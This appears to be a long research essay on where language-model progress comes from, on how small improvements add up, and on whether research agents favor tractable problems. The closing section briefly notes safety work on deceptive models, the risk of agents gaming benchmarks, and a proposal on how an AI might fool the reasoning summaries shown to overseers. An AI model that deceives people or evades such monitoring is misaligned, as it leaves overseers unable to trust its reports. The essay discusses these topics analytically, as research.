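A method with a gain of 2 needs half the compute. Successive gains multiply, so researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a gain of 4 counts twice as much as a gain of 2.

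Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from 231 models that came out between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of parameters $N$, the amount of text it trained on $D$, and its publication year $Y$:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y_0$ is a reference year, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The exponential terms let the error fall over time even if $N$ and $D$ stay the same. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the time it takes for the compute requirement to halve is

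$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{a/\alpha + b/\beta}$$

The estimated halving time for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This means the requirement fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. Developers also increased the compute they used about a millionfold over the period, so added compute contributed more than better methods did.

Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 7.2 for the transformer, which is about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of the progress would then come from other changes. But the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7, and they warn that their method can't reliably measure individual innovations or separate better algorithms from better data. It also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the study's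 authors, cites Parker Whitfill's critique that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

### A few large changes or many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by testing innovations directly. They varied one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5. All of them together, including the move to transformers, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9 at this scale.

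They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one piece at a time. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ calculations to 26-fold at $3\times10^{16}$.

A second improvement also became more valuable with scale. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected an earlier rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the value of both changes to the compute budgets of 2023:

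| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes in the calculation | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two largest changes therefore make up 88% of the progress in this reconstruction. But the table sorts changes by their effect, and a small departure from existing work can have a large effect. The 2022 correction, for example, changed only the ratio of text to parameters and kept the model's design. The transformer was a much bigger departure, though it also used existing parts, including the residual connections from Kaiming He's image classifiers. Counting those parts separately would attribute less of the gain to a single change.

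The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. The LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ calculations, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budgets, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the older methods might shrink the gap. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000 is also 6.5 times as large as Gundlach and colleagues' total. If small changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test accounted for the entire difference, the share of the two largest changes would still be 72%, down from 88%.

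More recent work attributes much of the progress to data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a representative model design and text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two. At their largest compute budget, $10^{19}$ calculations, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer designs a gain of 3.7.

The training data improved because people collected far more of the web and filtered it more carefully. A developer can test a new filter by training a small model on the filtered data, so this work suits an agent that makes small, measurable improvements. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with a similar observation about automated researchers.

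They also caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text. They add that many changes to model design were valuable mainly because they stopped large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up as a saving in compute. Some of those changes were small, so estimates of this kind may undervalue them.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates a 7.5-fold gain from methods that developers share, while the compute behind the leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold. It also reports that techniques specific to individual developers changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Published research may therefore give a poor picture of what companies have learned, whether in small steps or large ones.

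The overall rate remains very uncertain. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10-fold per year when all forms of training are included, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Patel and Han's experiments imply 1.57-fold per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that even similar figures can measure different things, because some refer to the cost of training a model and others to the cost of running it.

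### The human record in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public example of small improvements adding up. In its main track, contestants race to train a model to a fixed level of error on eight H100 processors. The first of the 77 records up to March 2026 was Karpathy's original program, which took 45 minutes. The next 76, four of them made with the help of AI agents, cut the time to 1.43 minutes, which is 31 times as fast, or an average speed-up of 4.6% per record. In June, an AI system lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Wang (2026).

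The speed-ups between successive *Modded-NanoGPT* training records have become much smaller over time. Jordan (2024) lists the times for the first 21 records, and the median speed-up between them was about 9%. The five largest speed-ups together made training 5.0 times as fast, and the other fifteen together made it another 3.1 times as fast. One of the five largest came from a new optimizer, Muon, but another combined four separate changes, so many individual changes were smaller than the list suggests. The next 56 records together made training only 2.1 times as fast, or about 1.3% faster per record.

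*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks the progress from one productive period into 16 changes. It roughly estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds, typically 1.5 seconds.

These gains are unlikely to be luck. The rules require enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that a new program reaches the target on average. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), researchers reran human records on their own machines and got nearly the same times.

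Many of the gains also hold for somewhat larger models. In October 2024, when the contest's small model trained about 3.5 times as fast as the original, Jordan applied the same methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This larger model matched the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a test of common-sense reasoning. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, so most of the speed-up remained in a model twelve times the size. Jordan expects some of the contest's other tricks not to scale.

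A later analysis by a member of Gundlach's team, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, also found similar gains at both sizes, though they were slightly larger in the small model. But 1.5 billion parameters is still tiny compared with leading models.

Karpathy has since added many of the contest's improvements to nanochat, his program for training small chatbots. Willison (2026) reproduces Karpathy's January 2026 estimate that he could beat GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Small algorithmic improvements explain only part of that 600-fold drop. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that computing hardware became about 10 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024, and that better use of data reduced the cost about threefold.

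The contest's rules favor small steps. Contestants can't change the training data, and they gain nothing from a method that helps only much larger models. Some early records also used techniques that other researchers had published years before, so progress from earlier years appears in the contest as a few months of gains. Averaged over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is a factor of about 1.6 per year.

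### Published improvements under fair comparison

A speedrun contestant has to beat a strong shared program, while people who write papers usually choose their own baseline. Many of the improvements reported in papers have shrunk or disappeared when other researchers tested them.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one program. They used the same training settings for nearly all of them and tried to keep either the number of parameters or the number of calculations about equal. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that these were correct.

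Some of the changes that helped made the model slower or gave it more parameters, and some came from the codebase Narang and colleagues used for their tests. The rest were mostly minor, such as a new activation function (the simple formula a network applies to the numbers passing through it).

This result is evidence against published improvements in general, but not against small ones in particular. Minor changes were among the few that held up, while most of the larger redesigns performed poorly. One of the minor changes, an activation function called SwiGLU, later became part of the standard design that researchers try to beat.

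Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used that newer design as their baseline in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 later modifications in a model with 1.2 billion parameters and scored each on 12 benchmarks. Six scored clearly higher than the baseline, six scored clearly lower, and seven showed no clear difference. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only the improvements from Softpick (0.9 percentage points) and HybridNorm (0.7) remained significant. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm failed in all three attempts.

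Both studies may have underestimated the new methods, because a new method sometimes needs its own settings. Researchers who test optimizers have found the opposite problem, in which inventors carefully tune their new method but not the old one.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW, the standard optimizer, with ten alternatives. Inventors of newer optimizers had often claimed speeds 1.4 to 2 times that of AdamW. But adjusting one setting, the learning rate, in a widely used AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW even if it was no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

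When Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the standard one. Muon was about 1.3 times as fast on a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on one with 1.2 billion. That is still a gain, and a variant of Muon was used to train Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. Another test, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute this mostly to that test's smaller batches, which meant that the model processed less text before each adjustment.

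These speed-ups measure how much text a model needs, not how long training takes. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison on equal data, but that AdamW was ahead on language models when the two were compared by training time. Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of that time. The test used small models and a basic version of Muon, and Jordan puts the overhead in the speedrun at under 2%. But *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the overhead also canceled some or all of Muon's advantage under a fixed time limit in image-generating models with up to 15 billion parameters.

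Sometimes another small change can rescue an improvement that failed to transfer. Optimizers normally shrink a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly at every step. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, instead held the overall size of each weight matrix $W$ constant:

$$W_{t+1} = R \cdot \text{Normalize}\big(W_t - \eta_t R \cdot \text{Normalize}(u_t)\big)$$

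$R$ is the matrix's initial size, $u_t$ is the update the optimizer computes, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. "Normalize" rescales a matrix to size 1. With this rule, Muon's speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%.

On the speedrun's optimizer track, which uses a much smaller model, Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without the rule. A researcher who had tested the rule with Muon on that track alone might well have abandoned it.

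### When small steps add up

Suppose a team finds fifty independent improvements of 2% each. If they all work and combine fully, the total gain is

$$1.02^{50} = 2.69$$

That happens to be almost exactly one year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. If only thirty of the improvements transfer to the model the team wants to train, the total drops to $1.02^{30} = 1.81$.

Small improvements therefore add up only if they are real, transfer, and combine, and if someone also finds the larger changes that make new improvements possible.

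It is surprisingly expensive to find out whether a small improvement is real. Suppose a change raises a score by half a point ($\delta = 0.5$), but the score varies by one point between identical runs (standard deviation $\sigma = 1$). With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the number of runs needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 63$$

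Detecting a gain half as large would take about 250 runs of each version. A loop that runs each version once and keeps a change if it scores higher would accept the half-point improvement 64% of the time, but it would also accept a useless change 50% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues' results were much less noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, but they would still have needed about 17 runs of each version to detect a gain of that size. Each run took about 16 hours on a machine with eight processors, so a single comparison would have taken more than three weeks on one machine.

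Transfer to the final model is harder to check because that model is usually too expensive to train twice. Researchers have to rely on smaller models and simpler scores, and both can be misleading. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one modification raised the model's prediction error by only 2.4% but lowered its benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points. The speedrun and Karpathy's autoresearch loop both score programs by how well the model predicts text, so their scores might not reflect a drop in accuracy like this one.

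Improvements that work separately may also overlap. The individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to 21.7, but the same changes together gave only 7.9, about two thirds of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale. If the team's thirty improvements overlapped to the same degree, the total would fall from 1.81 to 1.49.

Patel and Han's figures suggest a similar loss. Gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from model design would multiply to about 44 times, but their joint estimate of 1.57 times per year compounds to only about 15 times over six years. The speedrun largely avoids this problem because contestants usually build on the current record, so a new change has to help when combined with the earlier ones.

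Small improvements to one design tend to run out, as the falling gains per record in the speedrun suggest, but a larger change can start a new series of them. After contestants used Muon to set the third record, they improved Muon for the fourth and spread its extra work across processors for the sixth. People were still developing variants of it in 2026.

Such changes can be hard to recognize early. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs was much smaller at low compute, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse but large ones better. A loop that tests every idea on a small model and keeps only immediate gains would reject those methods. It would also need someone else to supply new designs for it to refine. Prime Intellect's agents were similarly good at tuning and combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

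## Whether preferring tractable problems is a defect

An agent that depends on others for new designs is limited, but whether that is also a defect depends on what the agent could have done instead and on who else is working. The charge that agents are wrong to prefer tractable problems rests on three claims:

1. Agents favor tractable problems, meaning those they are likely to solve with the time and resources at hand.
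2. The problems they pass over are worth more, even after allowing for their lower odds and higher cost.
3. Nobody else makes up for the loss, whether people or other agents.

The criticism fails if any of these claims is false. For example, if agents take the easy problems while people take the hard ones, that may just be a sensible division of work.

### Whether agents favor tractable problems

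The evidence that agents prefer tractable problems is weaker than critics suggest. When Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals blind, the agents' projects fell furthest behind the human papers on expected success, so they did not look like safe bets. Two other studies looked more closely at what models choose.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and let them decide what to test next. Working alone or in teams, the models proposed 415 small experiments, each meant to show whether a direction deserved a larger study. A separate agent then tried to run all of them, and three language models reviewed the results. About 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a direction that the paper had only suggested. Of all 415 proposals, 44% matched what at least one model had listed as a natural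 next step after reading only the paper.

The proposed experiments are mostly small steps, but Kanke asked for tests that could run on one graphics processor in 45 minutes. Kanke also did not ask human researchers to propose experiments from the same papers, and they might have listed the same obvious follow-ups.

The experiments also carried a substantial risk of failing. Each agent had to name in advance a result that would count as a pass. Among experiments that the auditors considered sound, 25% of those from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed, compared with 52% of those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two OpenAI models usually set themselves a stricter statistical test, which an agent trying to guarantee success would be unlikely to do.

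Baig and colleagues, who tested how well models judge AI safety proposals, also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more tractable. The models tended to prefer the less tractable one, with correlations between -0.28 and -0.44. Human researchers' choices correlated with those ratings almost as strongly (-0.29 to -0.42). This is probably because ambitious proposals tend to be both harder and more appealing, rather than because anyone dislikes feasible projects.

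The models may rate ambitious proposals highly, but as agents that have to carry them out, they may still switch to more modest projects after a few failures. The problem would then be more about persistence and testing than about taste.

### Why scientists choose soluble problems

Scientists have long defended a preference for tractable problems. The best-known defense comes from the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar. In *The Art of the Soluble* (1967), he wrote that if politics is the art of the possible, research is "surely the art of the soluble". He argued that a scientist's job is to solve problems, and that nobody admires a scientist for failing at one beyond his competence. But Medawar thought good scientists study the *most important* problems they think they can solve. In *Advice to a Young Scientist* (1979), he warned that dull problems yield dull answers.

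Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave a different reason in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called most research "normal science", in which researchers accept a shared theory and set of methods and use these to choose puzzles they believe have a solution. Curing cancer may matter more than any such puzzle, but the problem may not have a solution. Normal science can also lead to a new theory, because researchers who know exactly what to expect are the ones who notice results that don't fit. Enough of these anomalies can eventually bring down the old theory.

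This defense applies to an agent only if someone examines the anomalies. A keep-if-better loop discards every run that lowers the score, including anomalous ones. An agent that investigated its most surprising failures would learn more from the same small experiments.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, went further than Medawar. In a 1986 talk, "You and Your Research", he argued that large consequences don't make a problem important unless you have a reasonable way to attack it. He didn't consider time travel or antigravity important problems, because nobody knew how to start on them. But he didn't favor safe research. He would ask chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. He said the best scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one.

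In *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), Uri Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute, describes a procedure for weighing feasibility against interest. A researcher plots each candidate problem by how feasible and how interesting it is, then crosses out any problem that another one beats on both counts. The best choice among the remaining problems depends on the researcher, since a new student needs something fairly easy, while the head of an established laboratory can take on something hard. Alon also advises new students to wait three months before committing to a problem, because people tend to take the first one that comes to mind.

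By Alon's standard, an agent can defensibly pick the easiest problem on the frontier, but it makes a mistake if another problem was just as feasible and more interesting. Fujimura's early agent, which settled for a classic probability problem and left most of its time unused, probably made that mistake. Delaying the choice also sets an agent back much less than a student. An agent could draft and compare a hundred problems in an afternoon, so it has little reason to take the first one.

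Medawar, Hamming and Alon all treat tractability as necessary for a problem to be worthwhile. Their advice does not support an agent that chooses problems for tractability alone.

### Value, odds and cost

A simple formula shows when the preference is a mistake. If a project has probability $p$ of success, value $v$ if it succeeds, and cost $c$, its expected value per unit of cost is

$$S = \frac{p\,v}{c}$$

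Suppose a small project has an 80% chance of success, would be worth 1 if it succeeded, and needs 1 unit of resources. An ambitious project has a 5% chance of success, would be worth 30, and needs 2 units. The expected value per unit of resources is 0.80 for the small project and 0.75 for the ambitious one, so the small project is the slightly better choice. The ambitious project would be better if its chance of success were above 5.3%.

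An agent that considered only the odds of success would also choose the small project, but for a bad reason. It would still choose the small project even if the ambitious one were worth 300, which would raise the ambitious project's score to 7.5.

Agents might learn to take value into account. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citation data to judge which research ideas will have more impact. The researchers used it to train a second model, whose ideas were judged to have higher potential impact than those of strong existing models. The first model also worked on papers from later years and from fields it had not seen in training. But Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that the most novel papers take longer to become highly cited, so a model trained on early citations could learn to avoid novel ideas.

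Misjudging the odds can be as bad as ignoring the value. An agent that puts the ambitious project's chance of success at 2% instead of 5% will score it at 0.30. That error does no harm here, because the small project was the better choice anyway. But an agent that underestimates to the same degree would estimate a 10% chance as 4% and score a project at 0.60 instead of 1.50. It would then pass over a project almost twice as good as the one it picked.

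Experience corrects such errors slowly. Twenty attempts will all fail 36% of the time if the true chance of success is 5%, and 67% of the time if it is 2%. A researcher who has watched twenty ambitious projects fail therefore can't confidently say which figure is right, even though which project to choose may depend on it.

Kanke's agents were only moderately good at this kind of judgment. Their forecasts of which experiments would pass were better than a base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the experiment plans. The agents also ranked their five experiments by how much each was worth pursuing. Their top choice matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would, but there was no evidence that it did better than the experiment they had written down first.

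Some evidence suggests that the agents could have been bolder with little loss of quality. Kanke counts 126 experiments that went beyond the paper and were not obvious. Of these, 73 (58%) were also sound, valuable and new, compared with 121 of the other 289 (42%). Two strong models proposed two thirds of the bolder experiments, which may explain much of the difference. The bolder experiments passed their own tests less often, so an agent that selected for passing would have dropped many of the better ones. Language models made all of these judgments, and they have a poor record of judging novelty.

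The formula also leaves out what people learn from failure. If a failed attempt at the ambitious project teaches something worth 0.5, the project's score rises from 0.75 to 0.99, and it becomes the better choice. The failure adds this value only if somebody writes it up and others read it.

### Many agents making the same choice

So far the example has involved one project at a time. It changes a great deal when many agents choose at once. Suppose they have 100 units to spend between them, enough for 100 small projects or 50 ambitious ones:

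| How the agents spend 100 units | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 100 copies of one small project | 1.0 |
| 100 different small projects | 80 |
| 50 copies of one attempt at a large prize | 1.5 |
| 50 independent attempts at the same large prize | 27.7 |
| 50 different ambitious projects | 75 |

The copies of the small project are worth at most 1, because solving the same problem again adds nothing. The independent attempts at one large prize are worth

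$$30\,(1-0.95^{50}) = 27.7$$

Fifty copies of the same attempt either all work or all fail, so they are worth no more than a single one.

Variety matters far more than ambition in this table. Small projects beat the fifty independent attempts if the agents can find at least 28 different projects, because the agents can retry any that fail. The preference for small projects becomes a serious disadvantage when the agents run out of different ones or keep choosing the same one without noticing.

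The pooled budget also weakens the usual human reason for caution. A doctoral student with 10 units can make five ambitious attempts and has a 77% chance that all of them fail, while a company running fifty attempts has only an 8% chance. The student has good reason to be careful, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent that has picked up the student's habits from published papers, because the agent doesn't have to finish a thesis.

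Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, made the classic case for spreading people out in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists who are trying to find the structure of an important molecule and can choose between two methods. Suppose there are ten chemists. Method A has a 60% chance of being the right one and method B a 30% chance, and anyone who uses the right method has a 50% chance of finding the structure. If $n$ of them use method A, the chance that somebody succeeds is

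$$0.6\,(1-0.5^{n}) + 0.3\,(1-0.5^{10-n})$$

If all ten choose the more promising method, the chance is 60%. If they split evenly, it is 87%.

Kitcher pointed out that less noble motives, such as wanting credit, can produce a good split between methods. If the chemists on a successful method are equally likely to get the credit, each of ten people on method A has about a 6% chance of getting it. The first to switch to method B has a 15% chance. With these numbers, the chemists stop switching when seven are on method A and three are on method B, which gives the group an 86% chance of success.

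Copies of one model don't compete for credit unless somebody sets them up to, so ten copies told to choose the method most likely to work will probably all choose the same one. This is the clearest case in which a preference for tractable problems becomes a fault even though each agent has chosen reasonably. Assigning each agent a different direction can fix this, as it did for the nine agents in the weak-to-strong experiment.

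*Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery* (2015), by Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues, tests the same idea on real science. Like Rzhetsky's study with Foster and Evans, it uses a network of linked chemicals, in which a chemical with many links counts as important and a link between distant chemicals counts as difficult. From about 30 years of publications, the researchers inferred the strategy scientists seemed to use to choose what to study. The strategy was conservative, building mostly around well-known molecules, and it became more so over time.

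That strategy worked well while the network was young but became inefficient as the field matured. The researchers simulated thousands of alternatives and found that scientists would discover links much faster if they took more risks and published their failures. Their measure counts every discovered link as progress, whether or not it is useful, so it may exaggerate the value of strange combinations. But agents could easily adopt the second change, publishing failures, because they already keep records of them.

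Another famous argument for variety has held up less well. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated scientists exploring a landscape in which each location is an approach and its height is the approach's significance. "Followers" learned from approaches others had already tried, while "mavericks" avoided them. The mavericks found the peaks much more efficiently, and adding a few to a group of followers improved the group's results.

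Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied in 2015 that these conclusions resulted from errors in the original study. They showed that deliberately seeking untried approaches need not be the best strategy, and that the simulations gave no good reason to mix the two types. They also found that learning from others may not help much on more rugged landscapes, where similar approaches can differ greatly in significance. Their reply weakens the case for instructing agents to be contrarian, but it doesn't affect Kitcher's arithmetic, which only requires that the agents don't all choose the same method.

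There is good evidence that agents choose alike. One of Kanke's seven papers described a method for faster text generation and included an argument that it was correct. The four larger models, each working once alone and once as a team, all began by writing down the same check of that argument. Reading widely doesn't seem to prevent this. Zhong and colleagues found that large sets of agent proposals can cite literature as varied as that in human papers, yet rarely include the approaches people take.

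### Whether breadth pays off in machine learning

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that try more varied ideas get better results. They gave three agents eight machine learning problems, such as learning from few examples and protecting private training data. The original AI Scientist tried many ideas in parallel, AIDE built a branching tree of attempts, and Claude Code refined a single line of work. Each agent had three rounds of 100 steps.

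The AI Scientist got the best result on six of the eight problems, including one tie with Claude Code. Its changes to the code were also the most varied on average. Zou and colleagues first reported that variety and performance rose together on six of the problems. In the second version of the study, from February 2026, they report this relationship on only five, and for some of those only at a significance threshold that chance alone would pass 15% of the time.

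Even this probably overstates the benefit of breadth. Claude Code often quit early and completed only about 7% of its steps, so it explored less partly because it did less work. AIDE also stopped early in many runs. Zou and colleagues kept each agent's best result from the three rounds, which favors agents whose results vary a lot. The AI Scientist produced more varied changes with GPT-5 than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet got the best result on twice as many problems with Gemini.

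A fair test would give the same agent the same number of completed experiments and vary only how widely it searches. Without such a test, FML-bench offers weak evidence for broader search, and its results come from models that are now more than a year old.

### Who takes on the hard problems

People may do the work that agents leave undone. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. While that remains true, a cautious agent mostly does work that a person assigned. If it takes over the tuning that used to fill a researcher's week, the researcher has more time for riskier work.

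Researchers might not use the time that way, because publication and careers already reward caution. Easier refinement might even make ambitious work harder to publish, since every tuned improvement to the standard design raises the score that an unfamiliar method has to beat. If agents also start to set agendas, the people who now supply the variety will have less influence over what gets tried.

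### Famous problems that became tractable

Mathematics shows that experience can badly mislead researchers about their odds of solving a problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. Anyone relying on the historical record would have expected fewer than one solution a year. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

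Whether a problem is tractable depends on who is trying to solve it, and most of the text about tractability in models' training data describes what people can do. It was sensible for a mathematician to avoid these problems in 2020, but an agent that avoided them in 2026 because the literature it had learned from treats them as hopeless would have underestimated its own abilities.

OpenAI's approach was closer to attempting many problems that were each unlikely to be solved but valuable if they were. In October 2026 the company released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had posed to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result rises to between $1,000 and $11,000. A doctoral student would find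 a 9% chance of success unattractive, but at that cost the attempts are worthwhile.

Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model didn't succeed just by finding single exceptions that disprove general claims. djbinder found a similar share among AI solutions to the 300 most-mentioned problems, slightly below the share for human solutions over the past decade.

One of the October papers also shows how much a combination of known methods can achieve. It rules out a quarter of the region where the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis might have been, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a thin sliver. Leech and colleagues call its significance unprecedented. The paper also proves a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers such as primes), but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A reader who labeled ideas by type could therefore easily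 have classified it as synthesis.

None of this shows that the models prefer hard problems, because people chose the problems for them. Some famous problems also remain hard. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, chosen for interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). If it spent the whole budget, each solution cost about $10,000, near the top of the range for OpenAI's larger collection.

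An agent told in general terms to be bolder would waste a lot of effort. A better policy is to keep a list of important problems, as Hamming advised, and spend a little compute retrying them whenever a stronger model comes out. This suits mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof. It is harder to apply in machine learning, where a method may show its advantage only in a large model, and few people can afford fifty attempts at that scale.

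The value of a project can be as hard to estimate as its odds of success. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He still expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas to find many uses for them, some practical. An agent that scored projects by their immediate usefulness would have given nearly all 372 problems a value near zero.

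### Safety research and the problems without a score

In AI safety research, an agent may choose a problem because it comes with a score, and the score may measure only part of what matters. Anthropic's agents, for example, worked on ten faults in trained models, such as deception, and tried to raise a benchmark score for each. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The model stayed safer in Petri, an automated audit that uses longer conversations.

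These results are useful, and the tests on a larger model and in a different setting make it less likely that the agents merely gamed a benchmark. But Anthropic cautions that Petri and similar evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehavior, and it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Many safety questions don't have even a proxy measure. Baig and colleagues give the example of forecasting the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet. Another is whether a model is deceiving people, which can't be answered without knowing what it believes and intends. An agent that prefers problems with a quick, reliable score will rarely work on questions like these, however capable it becomes. If most of the danger lies in such questions, a long series of measured improvements could leave most of it in place and make AI look safer than it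 is.

It would help if models could recognize which projects matter. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which of two proposals was more important, the answers correlated strongly with the models' own preferences (0.56 to 0.83), so the models evidently do consider importance. But their importance ratings barely correlated with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated more strongly with those choices (0.36 to 0.51), although the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own.

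The researchers could be wrong about what matters, too. There were only ten, with six months to four years of experience in the field. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. In 21% of their disagreements, the main cause was that they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. One researcher defended a proposal as the simple first step that others would need, while her partner disliked it for lacking novelty. Scientists have not settled how much tractability should count, so agents can't copy the right answer from them.

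Baig and colleagues also describe an informal trial from December 2025, in which they submitted two AI-written proposals to a real selection round for safety research projects without telling the organizers. One proposal, on how an AI system might fool the program that summarizes its reasoning for human overseers, came 37th out of 74. The other came last, and proposed to list and test variations on a technique that had already worked.

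The models' most specific weakness was paying too much attention to the question they were given. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the models were told not to judge proposals by how well they answered it. But when two proposals shared a question, the models' explanations suggested that how well each one answered it drove 42% of their verdicts. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, although on only 18 pairs. An agent with the same habit could do excellent work on a badly chosen safety problem and have little reason to point out that the choice was bad.
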